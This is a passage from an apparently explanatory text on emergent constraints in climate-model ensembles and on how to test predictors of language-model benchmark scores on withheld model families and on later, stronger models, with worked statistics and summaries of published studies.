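| Size and persistence of temperature fluctuations (a version of Ψ) | Strong for both years | Weaker for year 140, with a different slope; little or no relation for year 280 |

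The single layer adjusts to a change in forcing within 10 to 20 years. By year 280 it has finished warming, and T is close to 7/λ. The warming by year 70 also depends mainly on λ, and solving the equation gives a value in year 280 that is 2.3 to 2.8 times as large. The relations are so tight because λ largely determines the warming at both dates.

Two versions of a model with a deep ocean can warm equally at first for different reasons. Suppose λ is 1.5 and γ is 0.5 in the first version, both are 1 in the second, and ε is 1 in each. Before the deep ocean has warmed much, T is roughly F/(λ + γ). In year 70 the forcing is 3.5, so both versions have warmed by about 1.75 °C, and no measurement of the warming up to then could distinguish them. Once the deep ocean has finished warming, T is F/λ, so the eventual warming at a forcing of 7 is 4.7 °C in the first version and 7 °C in the second.

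A researcher who had only the one-layer ensemble would find a strong correlation with a good physical explanation. The correlation would also pass perfect-model tests, because every held-out version would lack a deep ocean too. But the resulting prediction for a planet with a deep ocean would be wrong, despite its narrow uncertainty range.

The result for Ψ seems to contradict Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, who found that Ψ stays nearly proportional to climate sensitivity when a second layer is added, but both results can be right because much depends on exactly which warming is predicted. Williamson and colleagues predicted the eventual warming, using parameters typical of CMIP5. Sanderson and colleagues predicted the warming in year 280, while the deep ocean was still adjusting, and they estimated Ψ from only 70 years that also contained a warming trend.

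### Shared simplifications in real climate models

Real climate models include a deep ocean, but other parts of them are much simpler. Sanderson and colleagues discuss the example of soil, where microbes release carbon dioxide as they break down dead plants, and do so faster in warm conditions. Many climate models represent this process with similar formulas. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth explains most of the soil carbon in the CMIP5 models, but it fails to reproduce the measured amounts. In this respect CMIP5 resembles a perturbed-parameter ensemble. The well-known relation between yearly fluctuations in carbon dioxide and the carbon that tropical land loses under warming may largely reflect this shared formula. Hall and colleagues reported success for the relation in CMIP5, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a shared formula can persist from one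 generation of models to the next.

Models can also share errors because they omit the same process. A shortage of nitrogen limits how much extra carbon plants can absorb, and this limit may matter more as carbon dioxide rises. Sanderson and colleagues report that only one CMIP5 land-surface model included it. Williamson and colleagues offer some reassurance, because two climate models with a nitrogen cycle were close to the line in one carbon constraint. But if both models took their nitrogen cycle from the same land-surface code, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

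Sometimes an accurate observation makes a shared error worse. Williamson and colleagues give the example of rain that evaporates from leaves before it reaches the soil. Many climate models underestimate this, and may compensate with too much evaporation through the plants themselves, so that the total looks right. If a constraint uses evaporation through the plants as x, putting the correct real value into a line fitted to the incorrect simulated values gives a biased projection, and a better instrument would not remove the bias.

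A constraint is less exposed to such errors when the proxy closely resembles the target. Past warming is a fairly safe predictor of further warming under steadily rising greenhouse gases, because most errors affect both in the same way. This is why warming by year 70 predicted warming by year 140 in both simple ensembles. A seasonal cycle or a random fluctuation is a riskier proxy for a lasting change, because the response to it may have different errors from the response to a lasting change.

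Sanderson and colleagues therefore treat a very strong relation as a possible sign that the climate models are too alike, but a relation may also be strong when the physics is simple and the models have it right, as with melting snow. They also concede that someone can always imagine a more complete climate model. The criticism that current models are incomplete applies to every constraint, so by itself it doesn't show that any particular one is badly wrong.

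### Adding a term for the discrepancy

Williamson and Sansom propose including this doubt in the calculation. The usual method, like a perfect-model test, treats the Earth as one more draw from the ensemble. Statisticians would say it treats the Earth as *exchangeable* with the climate models. A researcher has reason to doubt this assumption if they can name a single process that affects y and is missing from all the models, and the usual range is then too narrow.

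In their version the Earth has its own line. Its slope, intercept and scatter are centred on those of the climate models but may differ from them, and the researcher states by how much. In the simplest case this adds one variance, for the discrepancy between the relation among climate models and the relation in reality. The worked example of an emergent constraint gave a projection of 3.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.57. With a discrepancy standard deviation of 0.5, this becomes

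$$\sqrt{0.57^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.76$$

The 90 per cent range widens from 2.1–3.9 °C to 1.8–4.2 °C. The probability of more than 4.5 °C changes proportionally more, rising from about 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. The best estimate stays at 3.0 °C because the term assumes the shared error is equally likely to go in either direction.

For published constraints, Williamson and Sansom derive the size of the discrepancy from a statement of confidence. A researcher who is 90 per cent confident that the relation is real accepts a 5 per cent chance that the true slope is zero or has the opposite sign. In the constraint from temperature fluctuations by Cox and his co-authors, the fitted slope was 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6. To leave a 5 per cent chance below zero, the standard deviation has to be 12.1/1.645, or about 7.3, so most of the uncertainty in the slope now comes from the discrepancy. The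 resulting ranges for climate sensitivity are:

| Confidence that the relation is real | Chance that the slope is zero or reversed | 66 per cent range (°C) | 90 per cent range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (99%) | 0.5% | 2.2–3.4 | 1.6–4.0 |
| Very likely (90%) | 5% | 2.1–3.5 | 1.4–4.3 |
| Likely (66%) | 17% | 1.8–3.8 | 0.8–4.8 |
| Coin flip (50%) | 25% | 1.6–4.1 | 0.3–5.3 |

The first row is almost the same as the original result, so including the term changes little for a researcher who is very confident in the physics. The choice of confidence therefore matters. To make it, Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining how much the slope might change in the next generation of climate models. For this constraint, the next generation was CMIP6, which soon followed, and the relation almost disappeared in it. Anyone who had called the relation virtually certain would have given a result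 like this a probability of about 1 in 200.

### Who decides how large it is?

One objection is that any estimate of the discrepancy between an ensemble and the Earth is a matter of opinion, because the ensemble contains no direct information about it. Two scientists can therefore use the same data and publish different ranges.

Williamson and Sansom accept that the answer will often depend on the scientist's beliefs. They reply that leaving the term out is also a judgement, because it sets the discrepancy to exactly zero, which is much harder to defend than a rough guess. They provide default settings so that researchers don't choose zero for convenience. Stating the confidence openly also lets other scientists dispute it on physical grounds. They decline to give a figure for the temperature-fluctuation constraint because they are not physicists. They also warn against using the method on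 a relation found by searching, since even the coin-flip setting assumes some physical reason to believe the relation.

The reply is convincing on whether to include the term, but not on how large it should be. Asking how large the discrepancy would have to be to change a decision can make the choice less arbitrary. In the worked example, a planner might need the probability of more than 4.5 °C to stay below 5 per cent. It does so for any discrepancy standard deviation up to about 0.7 °C, so scientists who disagree about whether the standard deviation is 0.3 or 0.6 °C can still agree on the plan.

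There is also some indirect evidence about the size of the shared error. The best estimates from the 11 constraints that Schlund and colleagues re-tested rose by about 0.4 °C on average between CMIP5 and CMIP6, although the observations were of the same Earth. Constraints also disagree with each other. Without a discrepancy term, Williamson and Sansom obtain 66 per cent ranges of 3.6 to 5.0 °C from the mixing of tropical air and 2.2 to 3.4 °C from temperature fluctuations. These ranges don't overlap, but that can happen by chance, so it is only mild evidence of a structural error. At the "likely" level of confidence they do overlap, at 2.6 to 6.0 °C and 1.8 to 3.8 °C.

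These comparisons can't detect an error shared by all the generations and constraints, so a cautious researcher would choose a larger discrepancy than the comparisons suggest.

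## Testing a predictor on language model families it was not fitted to

Public leaderboards list thousands of language models, but many are variants of the same few. A fair test of a predictor therefore has to withhold a whole family from the fitting data, as with related climate models.

### The procedure

The test resembles a perfect-model test with families in place of single climate models:

1. Assign every language model to a family.
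2. Set one family aside.
3. Fit the predictor to the other families. This includes every choice made along the way, such as which benchmarks to use and how to combine them.
4. Predict the target for each model in the withheld family from its proxy values, with an interval.
5. Compare the predictions with the true values and with a baseline, such as the average of the calibration set.
6. Put the family back, withhold another, and report the error for each family separately.

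The last step matters because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the predictor's typical errors for eight families are 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 14 percentage points. The average is about 4, but someone about to use the predictor on a ninth family needs to know that it was typically off by 14 points on one of the eight.

### Why a random split is too easy

Suppose the target y is the percentage of harmful requests that a language model refuses, and there are eight families of five models each. The proxy x is related to it by

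$$y = a + bx + u_f + e$$

where u_f is an amount that all members of family f share, perhaps because of their developer's post-training, and e is specific to each model. Let u_f have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and e one of 2.

If a researcher splits the 40 models at random, most held-out models will have siblings in the calibration set. A predictor that can recognise the family from a label, a name or a similar pattern of scores can estimate u_f from those siblings. With four siblings, its typical error is √(2² + 2²/4), or 2.2 points. For a family it has never seen, u_f is unknown and the typical error rises to √(6² + 2²), or 6.3 points. If guessing the average would miss by 8 points, the predictor's skill is 0.72 on the random split and 0.21 on a new family.

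Coverage also falls. An interval of plus or minus 3.7 points would contain 90 per cent of the true values in the random split, but only 44 per cent in new families.

A single straight line can't fit each family separately, so its error is about 6.3 points under either split. The random split is still misleading, because it implies that 40 independent cases support the line. By the effective-number formula used earlier for climate models, the 40 cases are equivalent to about 9 independent ones.

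### Observational scaling laws

Much of the work on predicting across families builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law relates a language model's performance to its size or training compute. Researchers usually fit one within a single family, which rarely has more than three to five publicly available sizes. Ruan et al. instead used about 100 public models from many families.

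Compute alone predicts performance poorly across model families. In their data, BLOOM, a large multilingual model, used 17 times as much training compute as Microsoft's small Phi-2, but scored 31 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Phi-2 scored 58 per cent. They therefore replaced compute with the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

They collected scores for 77 base models (models with pretraining only) from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three of these components captured about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the test scores, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third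 is mostly programming.

If S is a model's three component scores, C its training compute and f its family, the theory consists of two relations:

$$\text{accuracy on the target} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta^\top S+\alpha)}}, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

The first relation is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. As βᵀS + α rises from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, accuracy rises from 2 per cent to 12, 50 and 88. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly in larger models even though the underlying scores improve steadily. The second relation describes how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. Within families with a consistent training recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90 per cent of the component's variance.

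The family f appears only in the second relation, so according to the theory, once a model's benchmark scores are known, its family makes no further difference to the target. In the notation of the earlier example, u_f is zero. Withholding whole families would test this claim.

### What the held-out models tested

Ruan and colleagues instead split the models by training compute. Their calibration set contained the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and their held-out set contained the 30 with more. This tests whether data from weaker models can predict how stronger ones perform, which matters for forecasting the next release, but it puts models from the same family in both sets. For example, Llama-2-7B is in the calibration set, and its larger versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters are in the held-out set. According to the paper's list of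 families, 17 of the 30 held-out models have a smaller model from the same family in the calibration set. Only four come from a developer with no model in the calibration set.

Ruan and colleagues first predicted performance on four tasks for which earlier researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which are near zero in small models and rise sharply in larger ones. (The term is unrelated to emergent constraints.) The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many models below the usual compute limit were already almost perfect at the two arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues made that test harder by cutting the limit to a quarter of its usual value. The component scores predicted the stronger models' performance accurately, and much better than compute did. The fitted curves also gave reasonable forecasts for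 20 models released after the paper.

Ruan and colleagues next predicted how well language models perform as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. They withheld the top 10 per cent of models and predicted their scores closely from much weaker ones. But the withheld models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other, and the remaining models included weaker ones from both developers. Three successful predictions for two models are encouraging, but too few to establish an error rate.

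Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted how much models gain from writing out their reasoning before answering. They found that calibrating on 12 of the 47 models, selected as whole families, worked almost as well for these predictions as calibrating on all 47. This reduces the number of models that need to be evaluated, and suggests that many of the other 35 added little independent information.

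The predictor has no family label and only a few coefficients, so it has little capacity to memorise families. Sibling models from the same family therefore probably helped it less than they would help a more flexible method. How much they helped is unknown, because the compute split does not test the predictor on a full set of new families.

### Predicting unfamiliar tasks

Kearns (2025) later tested the same idea on a much larger collection of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The work is a master's thesis at Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics benchmark has little construct validity if its scores mostly depend on whether a model has seen the questions before.

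Kearns makes two objections to the component scores. He thinks the first component looks like a stand-in for model size, since it dominates the results and rises with the number of parameters. Principal component analysis also doesn't separate out measurement error, so if one benchmark has a confusing answer format, the resulting mistakes become part of the estimated capabilities.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, gives each benchmark its own error term and lets size influence the capabilities directly. To compare the two methods, he withheld one task at a time and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relation between these capabilities and scores on the withheld task using the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20 per cent.

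| Predictor | Mean squared error on the top 20 per cent | Skill relative to size |
|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 0 |
| Component scores, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.68 |

(The errors are on a transformed scale that allows for guessing, so they are not percentage points.)

The result supports the main idea of observational scaling laws, because scores on other tasks predicted performance on a new task much better than model size did. The advantage of the new method is less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 per cent of the gap in average error comes from a single task, which involves working out when someone could have been in a particular place.

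Kearns withheld tasks but not model families, so models from the same family were used for both fitting and testing. The models on the leaderboard have only 64 distinct architectures, an average of nearly 70 models per architecture. A predictor could pass his test and still fail on a developer's models if their scores on the old tasks relate differently to their scores on the new one.

### Withholding thirteen families at once

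Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *MODELLENS*, withheld whole model families when fitting their system, ModelLens, which recommends models for a task by predicting how they will rank on a dataset. It learns from 1.62 million public results for about 47,000 models, including image and speech models. It adds two scores for each candidate. The first is a general score based on the model's size and family. The second estimates how well the model suits the dataset, and also uses the model's name and description.

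For the family test, they removed every result for 13 families of language models that had driven much of the progress in open models from 2023 to 2025. They trained one version of ModelLens on the remaining results and compared it with a version trained on all the families. The held-out set contained 4,943 models and 19,850 ranking tasks. Each task was to rank the models on one dataset by one metric.

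Two of their measures matter most here. The top-ten score (NDCG@10) compares the first ten places of the predicted ranking with the best possible ten. Its maximum is 1. The rank correlation (weighted Kendall's τ) compares the whole predicted ranking with the true one, giving more weight to the top places. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Family | Ranking tasks | Top-ten score, withheld | Top-ten score, seen | Rank correlation, withheld | Rank correlation, seen |
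|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 8,404 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Granite | 11,654 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Phi | 1,501 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Falcon | 61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Zephyr | 59 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Aya | 43 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Llama | 2,277 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 5,103 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Solar | 87 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
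| Qwen | 3,262 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | 2,725 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| OLMo | 195 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 253 | 0.61 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.59 |

Each row covers the tasks that include at least one model from that family, so the rows overlap. Across all tasks, withholding the families lowered the top-ten score only from 0.76 to 0.72, but the rank correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.08. Cai and colleagues conclude that ModelLens can still identify the right group of strong candidates in an unseen family but can't rank them.

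They do not report a baseline for this test, so that conclusion is too generous. In another of their tests, ranking models by number of downloads gave a top-ten score of 0.71, even though the rank correlation was −0.10. The datasets were different, so the comparison is rough, but a top-ten score of 0.72 may be little better than what a useless ranking would get. The lists were also short, averaging about 18 candidates per task, and ten drawn at random from 18 would include the best one more than half the time.

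The breakdown by family helps explain the averages. The top-ten scores for Yi and Granite hardly fell, so Cai and colleagues say the system generalises to these families with almost no loss. But on tasks with Yi models, even the version whose calibration set included Yi ranked the candidates no better than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. The top-ten score fell most for DeepSeek, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen. Cai and colleagues suggest that these families introduced designs or training data unlike anything in the calibration set.

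Cai and colleagues also held out 375 models by release date, so older members of the same families could stay in the calibration set. The rank correlation was 0.40. The two figures come from different tasks, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the predictor's apparent skill comes from having related models in the calibration set.

The family test was harder than withholding one family at a time, because ModelLens had to predict modern language models without training on any of the 13 main families. ModelLens also had less information than an observational scaling law, which uses the new model's own benchmark scores. Its poor ordering shows that a model's size, name and description, together with other families' results, are not enough to rank the models in a new family, but given these differences it does not refute Ruan and colleagues' findings.

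### What counts as a family

All of these tests depend on how the researcher divides models into families. Ruan and colleagues list Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat as separate families of chat models, although the Vicuna 1.5 models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. One OpenAssistant model even includes the name of its base model, Pythia, in its own. Zephyr, one of the 13 families in the ModelLens test, began as a fine-tuned Mistral model. If a researcher withheld only Zephyr, its base model would stay in the calibration set.

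Distillation, in which a developer trains one language model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), makes the boundaries between families less clear. The student can acquire the teacher's tendencies without sharing its weights, architecture or developer. Phi, for example, was trained partly on synthetic text, and Ruan and colleagues note that its compute figures leave out the compute used to generate that text. If the calibration set includes a student, its teacher's behaviour is not entirely new to the predictor, even when the teacher is withheld.

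Developers do not always disclose such links, but shared mistakes can reveal them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two Llama models agreed 97 per cent of the time, as expected, because one is a version of the other that can also process images. But text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, agreed 99.87 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. A careful researcher would still put them in the same family, much as climate scientists group climate models by the similarity of their output.

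Since no single definition of a family is right, a researcher can repeat the test with progressively broader definitions, grouping models first by shared base model, then by shared developer, and then by known teachers and suspiciously similar errors. If the typical error is 4 percentage points with the first grouping and 6 with both of the others, then relatives from the same developer had been reducing the error and more distant ones had not. Broader families also leave fewer models for fitting the predictor, which raises the error by itself, so the researcher should measure the error after removing the same number of unrelated models.

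Overlapping training data cannot be remedied in the same way, because most large language models learn from much of the same public text. If models that shared this text counted as one family, that family would include nearly all of them, and holding it out would leave almost none for calibrating the predictor.

### Errors that different developers share

Kim and colleagues looked for shared errors in the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, HELM. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

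Some of this agreement comes from shared developers and architectures, but accurate models also agreed more with each other when they shared neither. The regression for HELM implies 62 per cent agreement between two models of average accuracy from the same company, and 74 per cent between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company and an architecture mattered more on the larger leaderboard, where the figure was 54 per cent for average models that shared both and 45 per cent for accurate models that shared neither.

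*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three competing developers, each answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made almost no difference. With an average correlation of 0.77, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

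Part of that correlation would exist even between ideal forecasters. If two of them correctly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it fails to happen, they make the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison suggests that chance outcomes don't fully explain the correlation, but the human figures come from earlier research on other forecasts.

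Neither study measured a proxy's error, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that withholding one developer's models may leave similar ones in the calibration set, especially among the most accurate models. Passing the test would then show only that the predictor works for another model of the current kind. If all developers' models behave well under test but badly in some situation nobody has measured, every withheld family will have the same fault and the test will not reveal it.

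Shared errors can also distort the ground truth, because researchers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. If the same judge grades both the proxy and the target, the two may agree because of the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

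### How many families a test needs

Even with perfect grouping and reliable grades, there are few families to withhold. Suppose a predictor gives a 90 per cent interval for the average refusal rate of each family, and all eight withheld families fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage is p and the families are independent, the probability of this result is p⁸. The lowest coverage that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is

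$$p = 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$$

If a predictor's intervals contain the true results for all eight families it is tested on, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its coverage is at least about 69 per cent. A predictor with a true coverage of 80 per cent would get all eight right about one time in six. If one of the eight results falls outside its interval, the lower limit drops to about 53 per cent.

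| Independent families, all inside their intervals | Lowest coverage consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 21 | 87% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The size of the errors is similarly uncertain. If the errors for eight families follow a bell curve around zero, the true typical error could be about 0.7 to 1.9 times the measured one.

Testing more models from the same eight families would make the estimate for each family more precise but hardly change these limits. Researchers also can't simply divide the families more finely. The 21 families of base models in Ruan and colleagues' collection come from only 12 developers, and 12 successes out of 12 would guarantee coverage of only 78 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the next family comes from the same population as those already tested. This assumption is doubtful for a more capable model with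 a new training method, so researchers also test predictors on later releases.

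## Testing a predictor on later and stronger language models

A developer's next language model will be newer than every model in the calibration set, usually more capable, and possibly trained with a method not used for any of them. Any of these differences can make a predictor fail on the next model, even if it works on a current model family left out of calibration. Researchers therefore need held-out sets that test each difference separately.

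### Later, stronger, or built by a new recipe

A researcher can test a predictor on *later* models by fitting it to releases up to some date and scoring it on subsequent releases with similar training compute. Testing it on *stronger* models means fitting it to the weaker models, whatever their dates, and scoring it on the best ones. Testing it on a *new recipe* means holding out every model trained by a particular method. An important recent example is the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

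Suppose that among the models of 2024, a benchmark score rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, from 30 per cent at 10²² operations to 60 per cent at 10²⁴. A researcher fits a line to these models and applies it to three models from 2025:

| Held-out model | Training compute | Predicted score | Actual score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, familiar amount of compute | 10²³ | 45% | 46% | 1 |
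| Old recipe, ten times the largest familiar amount | 10²⁵ | 75% | 66% | 9 |
| New recipe, familiar amount of compute | 10²³ | 45% | 70% | 25 |

The line is off by only one point for the first model. It overestimates the second model's score because scores rise more slowly beyond the range of the calibration set, and it badly underestimates the third's because the new recipe produces higher scores with the same compute. A researcher who tested only the first model would miss both of these errors.

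Few real tests separate the three so clearly. For instance, the move from CMIP5 to CMIP6 changed several things at once, which made it harder to tell why the older emergent constraints failed.

### Later models with familiar amounts of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a test on later models. They wanted to know what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, and whether the answer changes over time. Models with the same pretraining can differ widely in their scores after post-training, so they predicted a high boundary instead of an average. About 98 per cent of models should score no higher than

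$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta\log_{10}C)}}$$

where C is the pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the boundary and y₀ + L is the highest. They required β to be zero or more, so the boundary can't fall as compute rises.

They fitted the curve with a *pinball loss*, which penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it. Minimising this loss places the curve so that only about 2 per cent of the scores lie above it.

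Their main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers open-weight models. They divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the next three each lasting a quarter. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next.

On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. These four mostly test knowledge and general reasoning. On MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult competition problems, too many of the newer models exceeded the boundary in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

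If coverage is 2 points too low, at 96 per cent, then 4 per cent of models exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. A boundary that is much too high would also pass, because coverage can't exceed 100 per cent and so the error can't be more than 2 points. The pinball loss penalises such a boundary, and it also stayed stable on the four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the loss was 0.00493 for the curve and 0.00623 for a flat boundary that ignores compute, which gives the curve a skill of 0.21.

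Zhang, Jin and colleagues scored each boundary only where the two periods' ranges of compute overlapped, to avoid extrapolation. Their test therefore measures how well a boundary holds for later models, but not for larger ones. It also extends only one quarter ahead. Many models on the leaderboard share a base model, so some of the later ones are probably new versions of bases already in the calibration set.

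They also evaluated about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. Some belonged to new families, such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. The old boundaries still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again high-compute models on MATH Lvl 5. This check covers a longer period, but a boundary that is too high would also pass it.

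In a separate analysis, Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters. Over the whole dataset, it rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Lvl 5, a mathematics test, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Part of the increase may reflect more compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text.

If a new training recipe raised the scores achievable with a given amount of compute, Zhang, Jin and colleagues would expect too many models to exceed the boundary in the next period, and would then fit a new boundary. This is a sensible way to maintain a predictor, but it detects the change only after the new models exist, which is too late for anyone who used the old boundary to decide whether to train them.

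### Models better than any in the calibration set

A predictor can lose all its skill when the held-out models are stronger. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, showed this for methods that predict a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. These methods use complete results from older models to make the prediction.

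They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results for at least 84 models on each. The methods could use 50 questions per new model. In one test, a random three quarters of the models formed the calibration set and the rest were held out. In the other, the calibration set was the weakest half of the models and the held-out set was the top 30 per cent. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods:

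| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on randomly chosen questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on randomly chosen questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of models | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW, which corrects the simple average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

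The simple average doesn't use older models, so it is a natural baseline. The regression's skill relative to this baseline was 0.40 on the random split and about −2 on stronger models. A researcher who had seen only the random split would have recommended one of the worst methods for evaluating a new frontier model.

Adding more questions hardly improved the regression. A likely reason is that the regression gives the most weight to questions that separate weak models from average ones. Strong models answer nearly all of these correctly, so their answers don't show how far they are above the calibration set.

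AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) avoids most of this problem. It first predicts the new model's result on every question from the older models' results on that question. If the benchmark has N questions and the new model has answered n of them, the estimate is

$$\text{average on the } n \text{ questions} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\text{average prediction for the rest} - \text{average prediction for the } n\right)$$

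Suppose a new model scores 80 per cent on a sample of 50 questions from a set of 1,000. The predictions average 76 per cent for those 50 questions and 72 per cent for the other 950, which suggests that the 50 were slightly easier than the rest. The estimated score on all 1,000 is 80 + 0.95 × (72 − 76), or 76.2 per cent. Even if the older models were so weak that every prediction was 20 points too low, the two averages would still differ by 4 points and the estimate would be the same.

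This makes AIPW safe, but its advantage on stronger models was small and almost disappeared with 200 questions. Other researchers have since found the same pattern. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which also held out the top 30 per cent of models, a random sample of questions did better than every method except AIPW. *BayesAME* (2026) uses a stricter split. It holds out the ten best models and discards the next 20 per cent, which leaves a gap in performance like the one between two generations of models.

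Strength was not the only thing that mattered. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how similar each held-out model was to the calibration set, by comparing which questions the models got right:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Two models that are right 80 and 60 per cent of the time would agree on 56 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 78 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except the simple average, prediction errors tended to be larger for less similar models. A new recipe could therefore make predictions less accurate if the resulting model gets different questions right from the old ones, even if it is no stronger.

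Extrapolation to stronger models sometimes works. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws predicted the performance of stronger models well from weaker ones, perhaps because they use scores on whole benchmarks and a curve with few coefficients. Such a curve must still have the right shape for models stronger than those used to fit it.

### Sudden jumps and reversed declines

Several scaling trends have changed direction or speed. For example, the emergent abilities that researchers described in 2022 rose suddenly in larger models, and anyone extrapolating from small models would have missed the rise.

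Part of the explanation is how researchers scored the answers. Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors showed in 2023 that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the answer counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent and then jumps to 35 per cent.

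A forecaster can measure the success rate per step in small models, extrapolate it, and convert the result into a score for the whole task. That score can still rise suddenly, which matters when only a complete answer is useful. For example, a cyberattack that needs ten correct steps does no damage until a model can do all ten. Smoother measures also don't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and co-authors reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance, even on continuous measures, until a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) falls below a threshold.

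Ruan and colleagues' success with four such tasks is good evidence that emergent abilities are sometimes predictable, but they chose tasks on which models' scores had already jumped. If every existing model scores zero on a task, an S-shaped curve fitted to those scores can't show where the rise will begin.

Other trends reversed in larger models. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with a different word, and larger models were more likely to recite the original. Jason Wei and co-authors then tested models with about five times as much training compute. Performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further decline.

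Post-training may smooth out some of these irregularities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. This is more encouraging for forecasts of the best results developers can achieve than for forecasts of any particular model's results.

### New releases with a few known scores

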